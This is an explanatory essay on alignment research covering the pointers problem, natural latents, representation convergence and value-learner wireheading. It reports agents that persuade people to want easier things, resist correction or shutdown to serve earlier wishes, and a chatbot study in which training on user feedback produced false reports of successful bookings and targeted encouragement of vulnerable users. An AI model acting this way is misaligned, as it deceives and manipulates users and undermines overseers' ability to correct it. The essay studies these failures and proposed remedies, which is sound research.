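Wentworth defines the pointers problem as working out what in the world, or in another agent's world model, corresponds to the latent variables in someone's model, and what that correspondence means. If an AI uses the human model, it will repeat that model's mistakes, but if it uses a better one, the variables people care about may not be defined in it. Giving the AI a perfect model of the world wouldn't solve this, because people would still have their current model.

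### Curing depression without the concept

Demski says many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that sustain one another rather than a single hidden cause. For example, bad sleep leaves a man too tired to see his friends, loneliness lowers his mood, and his low mood keeps him awake. Demski asks us to imagine that this picture is too detailed for any human to grasp, and that people ask an AI to get rid of depression. The AI can follow every link between the problems but has no single variable for depression.

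The AI does have a variable for whether people believe that depression is gone, and it could aim at that instead. It might then coach patients to give cheerful answers to their doctors' questions, which nobody who asked for a cure wanted. This is the same problem as in the example of the forged letters.

The AI could also adopt the human model and look for a way to remove the hidden cause. But in that model, depression causes bad sleep and not the reverse, so treating a man's insomnia would remove one symptom and leave his depression unchanged. The AI's own model might show that a few weeks of good sleep would stop his symptoms from sustaining each other. If the AI ignored this, it would search for a cause that doesn't exist and overlook a treatment that works.

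### When the thing people care about does not exist

Depression is at least a rough description of something real. Wentworth's original example asked what an AI should do for a person who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts. The obvious answer is nothing, so Demski made the case harder. Suppose nearly everyone in a community tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they give this as their reason to be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then they learn that there are no ghosts.

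They might keep their moral rules and drop the explanation. They might drop every rule they had explained by ghosts, which would leave them with pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which rules they would have come to value anyway and which came from a mistaken ideology.

If an AI could predict how people would react, it could treat that reaction as revealing their values. Demski thinks this would be wrong if the people don't trust how they would react. They would want time and philosophical help first, so the AI would need some account of better judgment, such as coherent extrapolated volition.

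One reader of Demski's post found the case contrived, since most of a person's reasons for protecting his family have nothing to do with ghosts and would remain if he learned that ghosts don't exist. That is probably true of most people's most important values. Another reader replied that a much smaller example raises the same question: someone lights incense for the ghosts. Since there are no ghosts, the habit must have other explanations, such as conformity or a liking for incense, and some of these look a little like values. The AI has to decide which of them count as values before it knows whether to keep buying incense.

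### Translating concepts or trusting better models

Demski credits Wentworth with the idea of treating the human's ontology and the AI's as two languages. The AI would look for the most faithful translation of "depression" into its own variables and then pursue the translated goal. For example, it might translate "depressed" as "has at least three of these five symptoms".

Two translations can give the same result for every patient so far and a different one for the next. If four of the five symptoms on the list concerned sleep, appetite, work and company, a man who sleeps, eats, works and sees his friends but feels nothing would count as cured. If numbing people were easier than making them well, an AI that optimised the translated goal would numb them, as Goodhart's law suggests. Demski's own objection is that there may be no good translation. The AI should then recognise this instead of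 pursuing the least bad one, and he would like that caution to follow from its goal, not from an extra rule.

Demski's alternative starts from the person who needs help. People often believe that someone else can judge something better than they can. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who is also trained in philosophy and research psychology, and who won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. A patient might trust her judgment of how depressed he is more than his own. Similarly, an AI could pursue people's values using whichever models people have reason to believe track what they care about.

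Under this proposal, the AI's estimates should match the truth, as far as people can tell, rather than people's own estimates. Suppose a doctor correctly judges whether a patient is depressed in 80 cases out of 100. An AI that copied her would always agree with her and be right 80 times. An AI that was right 95 times could agree with her at most 85 times, even if all its mistakes were also hers, so designers who rewarded agreement with the doctor would get the less accurate AI.

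Wentworth replied that he had reached a similar view, and that people probably have to rely on this approach at some level. Its weakness is that people can misjudge who tracks something best. The community in the ghost example might believe that a medium tracks their ancestors' moods better than anyone else, and an AI that adopted the medium's model would put its effort into séances. Demski accepts that the standard is subjective. If a latent variable may not exist objectively, people have to decide what would count as a more accurate model of it. They can at least check whether a theory of depression leads to treatments that work, but it is harder to think of a similar check for dignity.

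Demski adds that people may not need to settle this for every concept. They could approve of an AI's actions because they expect good results, even if they can't tell whether the AI tracks depression. The AI might drop the concept and restate people's values without it, if people's own standards for revising concepts allowed that.

### When two agents' concepts must match

Translation would be safer if some concepts had to appear, in some form, in every adequate model. Wentworth and David Lorell call such concepts natural latents. *Natural Latents*, a 2024 introduction, explains the idea with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She copies the drawing, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds new random purple lines. The two pictures have only the green lines in common, so those are all anyone needs to remember from Alice's picture to predict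 Bob's.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a later paper with the same main title, states two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as the two pictures, and let Λ be a latent variable, such as the pattern of green lines.

- Mediation: once an agent knows Λ, neither part carries any further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In terms of entropy, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

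The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. A scientist can estimate it from any fair-sized portion of the gas. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing about the positions of the molecules in one portion from those in a distant one.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Roughly, everything that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's variable. If Alice can work out her variable from either part alone, it belongs to what they share, so Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent variable, and Alice's variable is a function of both choices only if each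 part alone determines it. If Bob's variable is also natural, each variable can be worked out from the other.

The result also holds approximately. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches almost always give the same answer, unless the coin is nearly fair. If she sees only the second batch, her average uncertainty about the first batch's answer is 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that somebody who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

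The difficulty for human values is that a natural latent doesn't always exist. Let X₁ be how a patient sleeps, X₂ be his mood, and the candidate latent be whether he is depressed. Suppose a third of patients sleep badly, and 30 percent of them are depressed, compared with 5 percent of the others. Uncertainty about whether a patient is depressed is 0.57 bits before learning how he sleeps and still 0.48 bits on average afterward, so redundancy fails badly. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into larger chunks. A detailed diary of March and another of April might each reveal depression quite reliably. But if insomnia in March directly causes low mood in April, depression doesn't account for everything the two diaries share, and mediation fails.

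The guarantee also covers only the parts of the world about which the two agents make the same predictions. An AI that predicts the course of depression much better than people do would not meet that condition, even though its better predictions are the reason to ask for its help. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that Bob's variable determines Alice's. Somebody still has to find the function that connects them, and that function might be very complicated. Even if Bob could compute Alice's variable, he would not necessarily care about it.

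The 2026 post *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples and very rarely dealing with friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. One reader proposed honesty as a test. A man who puts down an ant trap deceives the ants, but few people would call him dishonest, perhaps because honesty applies only between agents who communicate on a similar level. The reader worried that a superintelligent AI might regard people the way people regard ants. Another reader argued that "honest" partly means that the behaviour is good. If so, two agents could agree on every prediction about what someone will say and still disagree about whether he is honest.

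### Do separately trained networks form matching concepts?

An AI's concepts might match people's in practice even where no theorem guarantees it. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge overwhelming, but notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging towards.

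In a typical test, researchers give 1,024 pictures to a vision network and the matching captions to a language model. For each item, they find the ten others that each network represents as most similar, called its nearest neighbours, and count how many appear in both lists. If the picture of a tram lies near the picture of a bus, the caption about the tram should lie near the caption about the bus. Unrelated networks would share about 1 percent of neighbours by chance.

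In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated this test on 204 pairs of networks and also examined scores that compare the whole arrangement of items instead of only the neighbours. These scores tend to rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common, partly because researchers report the best match between any two layers, and larger networks have more layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and measuring how high the scores went. The correction lowered the correlation between one whole-arrangement score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

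This suggested that networks agree only about close neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tested the same number of pairs and disagree. They linked all the items in each network into a single tree, using the shortest links that would connect everything, and counted the links that two trees shared. More capable models tended to agree more by this measure too. The networks agreed much less about distances. Under a harsh test, in which a 1 percent difference in length cut a shared link's weight by almost two-thirds, less than 6 percent of the original score remained, compared with more than 80 percent under the most lenient setting. The networks seem to agree about which things belong together, but only roughly about how close they are.

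Larger tests are less encouraging. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement about nearest neighbours falls as researchers add more items, and that vision and language networks agree well about broad classes but less well about the finer ordering within a class. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this drop to the method. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest to a Labrador may be dogs of any kind, while among a million they may be Labradors lying on sofas, and it is much harder for two networks to match on neighbours that specific. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that more capable models still agree more if the captions are clean and informative. But a vision network and a language model agree far less than two networks of the same type.

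All of this evidence comes from captioned pictures and videos, so it mostly concerns things that people can film. Comparisons between networks and people often have the same limitation. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes the large collections of concepts that researchers use for these comparisons, such as THINGS, which also consist of objects.

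*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and language models judge sentences, including sarcasm and slang. The models' ratings were fairly close to people's, but the two groups matched less well on which sentences they treated as similar. In the second of two studies, the correlations between the models' and people's similarity patterns ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 for sarcasm and young people's slang, and people agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them.

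### Moral concepts

Two recent studies of moral concepts inside language models seem to contradict each other. Both use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. For each moral foundation, such as care or loyalty, they took a model's average internal state while it read short scenarios about that foundation and subtracted its average state for other scenarios. This gave them a direction inside the model for each foundation. When the models read Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, these directions separated the posts in line with the labels. Pushing a model's internal state along one of the directions also changed its moral judgments in predictable ways.

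Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 23 models and 251,334 human judgments. They averaged each model's internal states for typical examples of care, did the same for its opposite, harm, and measured how similar the two averages were on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). They repeated this for the other foundations.

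| Opposed concepts | Average similarity | Models with a similarity above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

Li and colleagues also tested whether models capture how typical each case is of a concept. People regard a killing as a more typical case of harm than a slap, so a model with the same concept should represent the killing as closer to its average representation of harm. Across all models and categories, the correlation between closeness and human ratings of typicality averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. Noise may have lowered these correlations somewhat, because each rating came from a single person.

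The two results are compatible, because Yu and colleagues tested whether models distinguish care from loyalty, while Li and colleagues tested whether they distinguish care from harm. A model could represent a nurse's kindness and a nurse's cruelty as similar because both concern how people treat the weak. It would then do well on the first test and badly on the second. The second distinction matters more for an agent that is supposed to look after people. Both studies used situations that people had already judged, so neither shows whether a model's concept of harm would still match the human one in situations that only a much more capable AI could bring about.

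## Would an agent that aims to satisfy people try to change them?

An agent can raise its score by improving what the score measures or by changing whatever produces the score. For example, a cleaning robot could set its own scoring box to always give the maximum score. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading because a change in design solves it. If the robot uses its current scoring box to judge each future it predicts, it gains nothing by tampering with the box.

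This design removes the robot's motive to alter the box, but the robot may still gain by feeding it false information. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski gives the example of a system that has learned from pictures to recognise bridge-building. It could satisfy the current box by playing a video of bridge-building on a television in front of its own camera. Demski proposes that the box evaluate the system's model of the world instead of the picture, since the model contains a television and no bridge.

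The hard problem of wireheading is that no designer has such a box for human values, and an agent that can talk to people can change what they want.

### When persuasion pays

Suppose a patient recovering from a stroke tells his care robot that he wants to walk to the garden by the end of the month. If the robot helps him practise, he succeeds with probability 0.6. The robot could also persuade him that he would rather watch the birds from his window, and this always works. An outcome scores 1 if he gets what he wants and 0 if he doesn't.

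| Plan | Scored by what he wants at the end of the month | Scored by what he wants today |
|---|---|---|
| Help him practise | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Persuade him to prefer the window | 1 | 0 |

If the robot is scored by his later wishes, persuasion scores 1 and practice 0.6. Persuasion would still score higher if practice worked 99 times in 100, so making the robot a better physiotherapist doesn't remove the problem.

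The case also differs from the one in which forged letters misled a father about something he cared about, his daughter's happiness. The patient at the window has no false beliefs about where he is or what he is doing, and if asked, he will truthfully say that he has what he wants. But when he asked for help with walking, he would have been dismayed to learn how the month would end.

### The term that persuasion changes

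A value learner of Dewey's kind weights each candidate value function U by P(U | h), the probability that U is the right one if history h comes about. Suppose one candidate gives a point for a walk in the garden and another gives a point for a contented day at the window. If "right" means "what he wants at the end of the month", persuasion leads to a history in which the garden candidate has weight 0 and the window candidate has weight 1. With no walk and a contented day at the window, that history scores 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The robot gets its point by shifting the weight from a value function that is hard to satisfy to one that is easy to satisfy.

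The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* argues that such an agent can't wirehead in the traditional sense, because updating the weights is an abstract process, not a physical one. However, the agent can still influence the evidence the update uses. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent that learns by asking questions might do this. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, ask leading questions, or bribe and threaten people.

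Designers can't just delete the term P(U | h), because it also gives the agent its reason to ask. Armstrong looks for a condition that permits learning but not steering. He imagines an agent that is evenly split between thinking it should bake cakes and thinking it should kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that its programmers will say "cake" if it asks. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays half convinced that deaths are good, so three of them score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and it chooses not to ask. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have schemed to get the answer "cake".

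Armstrong's first condition is that no action may change the agent's expected probability for any candidate:

E[P(U) after action a] = P(U) now, for every action a and every candidate U

An honest question meets this condition. If the agent thinks both answers are equally likely, its expected later probability for cake is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the same as now. The agent in the example breaks the condition, because it knows that asking would raise the probability to 1 but keeps it at 0.5 until it asks. If an agent meets the condition and knows what it would learn about its values, it already holds those values.

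The first condition is not enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of an easy product or one of a hard product, and will learn which product is easy before it starts. Without advice, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable adviser would tell it that the right product is the hard one, it would score only 1, so it avoids the adviser. Cake is as likely to be hard as easy, so the adviser's statement leaves the overall probability that cake is right at 0.5, and the condition holds. But if cake is easy, the statement lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact.

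He also proposes an "indifferent" agent, which pursues only one value function until its overseers switch it to another, and gains nothing by helping or hindering the switch. Such an agent has no motive to manipulate its overseers, but it also has no motive to learn from them, so it would not ask questions to improve its values.

The care robot can't meet Armstrong's condition if its goal is to satisfy whatever the patient wants at the end of the month. His final wish depends on whether the robot helps him or persuades him, so no single probability today can equal the expected later probability under both plans. To remove the robot's motive to persuade him, designers have to score outcomes by wishes that the robot's actions can't affect.

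### His wishes today, or his wishes at the start

Demski considers an agent that helps only the person as he is now, or as he was a fraction of a second ago, so it is too late to influence him. Such a robot gives persuasion a score of 0 and helps the patient practise. If his daughter later talks him out of wanting the garden, the robot's goal changes too.

The drawback appears when people disagree with their earlier selves. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant that serves Alice's current preferences will order the food. But when she first asked for help, it was serving the preferences she had then, so it had a reason to make that order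 harder to place, perhaps by deleting the delivery app. The assistant works against its own later goal, just as Alice works against hers. Demski accepts this drawback, since nobody can be fully aligned with a person who isn't aligned with herself.

An assistant could instead serve Alice as she was when she switched it on. This would keep its goal stable but make the assistant harder for her to correct. It might manipulate the later Alice, or stop her from shutting it down, to carry out what the earlier Alice wanted. Demski notes that a system working as intended would do this only if the earlier Alice would have endorsed it, but that gives her little protection if she has since changed her mind for good reasons.

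Carroll and colleagues study these choices in a model where a person's reward function can change from one step to the next, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first theory −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one +100. If each theory is scored by Bob's wishes when he sees it, three in a row total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead converts him.

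If Bob's initial wishes determine the AI's score, the AI leaves him alone, provided he starts out as his ordinary self. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him that way and pushes him back if he recovers. Asking him again every few months what he wants might not help, because if he never gets away from conspiracy theories, he will keep asking for more.

An agent that serves someone's initial wishes may also change those wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet although it wouldn't make him happy. If an AI encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, rating every further step −10. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his new wishes don't affect its score.

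Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all. Their other six also have costs:

| Wishes that set the score | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at the end | The AI has free rein to change them, and in Bob's case it gains by doing so even in a single step |
| Those at each moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, because it wins a click now and loses the reader's trust later |
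| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve their wishes, and it may still change them, as in Derek's case |
| Those at each moment, but the AI must not alter how wishes develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those that somebody has judged to be correct, as in CEV | Somebody has to make that judgment, and Derek's problem remains |
| Every set of wishes the person could come to have, none of which may rate the AI's plan below inaction | If the possible wishes disagree enough, as they do for Bob, only inaction qualifies |

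They conclude that all eight rules either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. They ran no experiments, and their examples are only a few steps long, so the results show what each rule can lead to but not how often. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change, and mostly do it acceptably, without settling which wishes should count.

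### Ignoring the effects that run through people

Another repair lets the agent influence people but removes its reason to do so. Before choosing an action, the agent deletes from its model every causal path by which it could manipulate anyone. Demski thinks this idea comes from Armstrong. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) works out a general version. It calls part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what they want for it and an agent could easily do harm by influencing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

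The care robot can affect its score by changing what happens to the patient or by changing what he wants. Farquhar and colleagues propose that it count only the first effect. To judge a plan, the robot predicts what would happen to him under the plan, but assumes his wishes develop as they would if it took some default action, such as doing nothing. Persuasion then scores 0, because in this calculation he still wants to walk to the garden. Unlike an agent that serves only his present wishes, the robot can allow for changes it expects to happen anyway, such as his daughter talking him out of the walk.

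Farquhar and colleagues test the method on an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The modified agent treats the person's position as delicate and evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way, because it ignores only its own influence on the person's position.

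In a second experiment, simulated recommendation systems chose articles for ten types of user. The systems earned a point for each click, and users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. An ordinary system gradually encouraged tastes that were easier to predict. Systems that ignored their own influence on users' preferences changed those preferences more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, so an agent can change people as a side effect without having a motive to.

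The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, or unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to influence it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but not when they fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear arguments from many sides, but they admit that stability is hard to prove. Designers must also decide which parts of the world are delicate, and need a causal model of how those parts respond to the agent. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't provide the necessary numbers, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

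Demski also writes in *The Pointers Problem* that he doesn't know how an agent would tell manipulative paths from harmless ones. Another problem arises if people adopt whatever values the AI suggests. If the AI ignores that influence, it will serve a mixture of all the values it might have suggested, each weighted by how likely it thought that suggestion was. The result would depend more on the AI's starting assumptions than on the people.

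An agent that pretends it has no influence can also make foolish plans. In Demski's example, Sally has built an AI that must not manipulate her. She and Ben are in the same room, hear everything it says and are equally easy to persuade. Sally is baking bread, and Ben keeps interrupting her. The AI praises the sunshine, expecting Ben to go for a walk. It treats Sally as immune to persuasion, so it expects her to stay with the oven. They both go for a walk, and the bread burns.

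### A supervisor inside the agent's head

Christiano's approval-directed agents are an attempt to solve the hard problem the way today's scoring box solves the easy one. The agent picks each action by how much its supervisor would approve of it, instead of planning to maximize her approval in the long run. A plan to brainwash the supervisor would get a low score, even though she would be delighted afterwards, because the score depends on what she thinks of the plan before it has affected her, and she would be appalled.

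In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes compares this with human pride. IDA is iterated amplification, Christiano's method for building such agents, which Byrnes doubts would work well. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being disgusted by it. Byrnes argues that Alex judges his plans by this imagined reaction instead of the real Hugh's, which protects the real Hugh from manipulation.

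One reader suggested that Alex might just be afraid that Hugh would find out and be angry. In reply to a similar doubt, Byrnes said that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will ever know. He needs only a few such people to show that a brain can work this way. He also says that other motives may outweigh pride.

Byrnes takes two unsolved problems from Demski. The first is that no supervisor can judge every plan. Even one person considers several plans a second, and a machine's plans would use concepts from a world model that people can't read. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for its supervisor, which may be wrong. Alex has the same problem, because his beliefs about Hugh guide him, and Hugh may not value honesty. Another reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good.

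The second problem is that the supervisor's ignorance limits the agent. Byrnes imagines an AI working on nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The supervisor doesn't know what these are, so an accurate imitation of her doesn't either and can't judge the plan. An agent that plans ahead using its own judgment may achieve more, and its developers will be tempted to prefer it. Byrnes doesn't know whether the analogy with pride leads to a solution to either problem.

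### Advice or manipulation?

Even a perfect imitation of the supervisor may not be enough if the agent changes her slowly. The care robot could suggest one fewer lap each week and mention the birds a little more often. The patient might approve of every suggestion because the previous ones had already changed what he wanted, and by the end of the year he would be at the window watching the birds instead of doing his laps.

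Byrnes takes up this difficulty in a later post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He looks for a precise difference between good counsel and manipulation but doesn't find one that would solve his problem. Harms, for example, once proposed as a stopgap that an AI should avoid changing people's values from what they would be if it did nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage the AI from even discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what people want, though he later acknowledged that he might have overstated this.

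Byrnes thinks an adviser who gave people relevant information without caring what they ended up wanting would be a bad teacher. A physiotherapist who explains why an exercise matters has to notice when her patient has misunderstood and look for a better explanation. She is trying to change what he believes, and what he believes affects what he wants. Byrnes expects people to need this kind of help from AI to understand surprising facts, including facts about AI safety.

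An AI could also judge its influence by what the person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. Influence would count as counsel if it moved the person towards that conclusion and as manipulation if it moved them away. Byrnes has some concerns about this definition but considers it worth pursuing. He doesn't know what training would give an AI such an abstract motive.

Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no precise definition, because the ordinary idea of it treats free will as uncaused. On that view, a person acts freely if the chain of causes starts with his own will, and he has been manipulated if it starts with someone else's. An AI that understood people very well would see causes behind all their wishes, so no point in the chain would stand out as its start. The ordinary idea can still be useful, because people agree about many clear cases, such as lying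 about what a button does, and an agent that avoided only those would be much safer than one that avoided none. But Byrnes is worried about an agent with some other strong goal, which would have a reason to look for the unclear cases.

### A copy inside the ideal society

An agent may still have this problem if its target is a verdict that no real person gives. Coherent extrapolated volition, for example, refers to what an idealised humanity would decide. An AI can't persuade people who exist only in a thought experiment, but Demski describes a case in which it might still influence them.

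The AI can't simulate the whole ideal society, so it reasons about what that society would decide. It realises that the society would want to understand the real world before giving a verdict, so it would build a detailed simulation of the world, including an exact copy of the AI. Suppose the copy could break out of the simulation and take control of the society's decisions. Because the copy is exact, it does whatever the AI decides to do in the same situation. If the AI decides to take over, its copy does too, and the society's verdict becomes something very easy to satisfy, which means the AI has tampered with its own goal without doing anything to real people.

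This case needs several unlikely assumptions, and Demski doesn't insist that anyone should worry about it. But it shows that a goal can have a fixed definition and still depend on what the agent decides. Today's scoring box protects the cleaning robot because the robot can consult the box before it chooses. The AI in this case can only estimate the verdict, which depends partly on the AI's own choice. Designers could require it to ignore this dependence and count only its effects on the real world, which again leaves some paths out of the calculation.

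The agent that serves people as they are now has a similar weakness. If time travel were possible, the agent could go back and change what people want today. One reader answered that an AI could read people's wishes from its model of the present before considering any action, so a trip to the past would not change the wishes it uses to judge the trip. The reader conceded that such an AI might be confused about what time travel does.

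Demski's "very hard problem of wireheading" is to say what an agent should do if nothing its designers do can make manipulation impossible. He doesn't expect a perfect solution, but he thinks there should be some elegant account of what it means to serve someone you could manipulate. He considers deleting the manipulative paths probably the best attempt he has seen.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

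Chatbots can be used to test what happens in practice when an agent is scored by people's later approval. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to scoring by a person's final wishes, because annotators compare answers after reading them, when any influence has already had its effect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a more direct form of this training, in which users give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

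In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which is ordinary deception. It also learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. As in the care robot's plan for the window, the chatbot tried to change what people wanted when it couldn't provide it.

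In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The trained chatbot left out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often. Williams and colleagues had designed this setting so that users would enjoy the harmful action and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, a setup they call unrealistic. In the other two settings, the chatbot mostly supported what users already wanted or believed. It encouraged people who were tempted by drugs or violence and agreed with extreme political opinions. This sycophancy can do serious harm, but it is weaker evidence that a chatbot will try to change people.

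Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on personal problems with a population in which as few as 2 percent of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while still giving the others proper advice. A random sample of its conversations would have included few or none of the harmful ones. However, the researchers had made the vulnerable users easier to recognise by having a language model write descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

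Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced harmful behaviour only a little but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could have falsely reassured developers. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original model.

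These early results come from a small model and simulated people, so they can't show how often real users would encounter this behaviour. They also test only training on later approval, without any of the repairs that would score a plan by a person's present or uninfluenced wishes. But they show that a chatbot can learn to steer its users even when nobody asked it to and its earlier safety training discouraged it.

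The chatbot may not have been trying to manipulate anyone. When Williams and colleagues gave trained models a private space to write down their reasoning, some of that reasoning was consistent with deliberate strategy, but more often it was a strained argument that the harmful advice was good for the user.

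## Would training favour a short reference to human values?

Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot that talked its users out of their trips by adjusting its internal numbers until it earned better ratings. Any goal it acquired came from that process. A designer who wants an agent to aim at "what this patient would want" can likewise choose what to reward but can't write the goal directly into the network. Many different goals would produce the behaviour she rewards. Which one the network ends up with depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that make training settle on one solution when several fit the data equally well. If training favours simple solutions, a one-line pointer might have an advantage over a long list of values.

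### Where the detail goes

Arbital measures the complexity of human values by their description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces them. But a program can be much shorter if it can read other information first. For example, "the same as yesterday" is a complete instruction only for a nurse who has the patient's chart, which may be forty pages long.

Let K(M) be the description length of a world model M, and let K(V | M) be the length of the shortest program that produces human values V when it can read M. The length of the two together is roughly

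K(M, V) ≈ K(M) + K(V | M)

Suppose the world model takes a billion bits and a full statement of human values takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, as in Arbital's illustration. An agent with the full statement as its goal takes 1,000,008,000 bits. If the world model already represents people and the details of what they want, a goal that refers to this part of the model might add only a few dozen bits to the billion.

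The pointer adds little to the program's length only because the agent needs a world model anyway. If the agent had no other use for the model, the program would be far shorter with the written list of values. A system that has to predict what people say and do must represent their wishes in some form, so training will tend to produce that part of the model whether or not a goal refers to it.

### One concept in a million

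Suppose the world model contains a million numbered concepts, and each goal consists of one concept's number and a standard instruction to bring about as much of that concept as possible. The number takes about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000), whether it refers to "what people want" (concept 412,077, say) or "what raters reward" (concept 733,518).

If every extra bit halves the chance that training settles on a goal, the written list is 2⁷⁹⁸⁰ times less likely than either pointer, and the two pointers are equally likely. A preference for brevity therefore favours pointers over lists, but it doesn't favour a pointer to people's wishes over a pointer to their ratings, or the reverse.

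The reference to human values may be longer than its rivals. Designers probably want something closer to "what these people would want if they knew more and the agent hadn't influenced them". If that takes five concepts of about 20 bits each, the goal is about 100 bits long, not counting any instructions for combining them. It then starts out 2⁸⁰ times less likely than a 20-bit rival, and the training data would have to favour it by the same factor to make the two equally likely.

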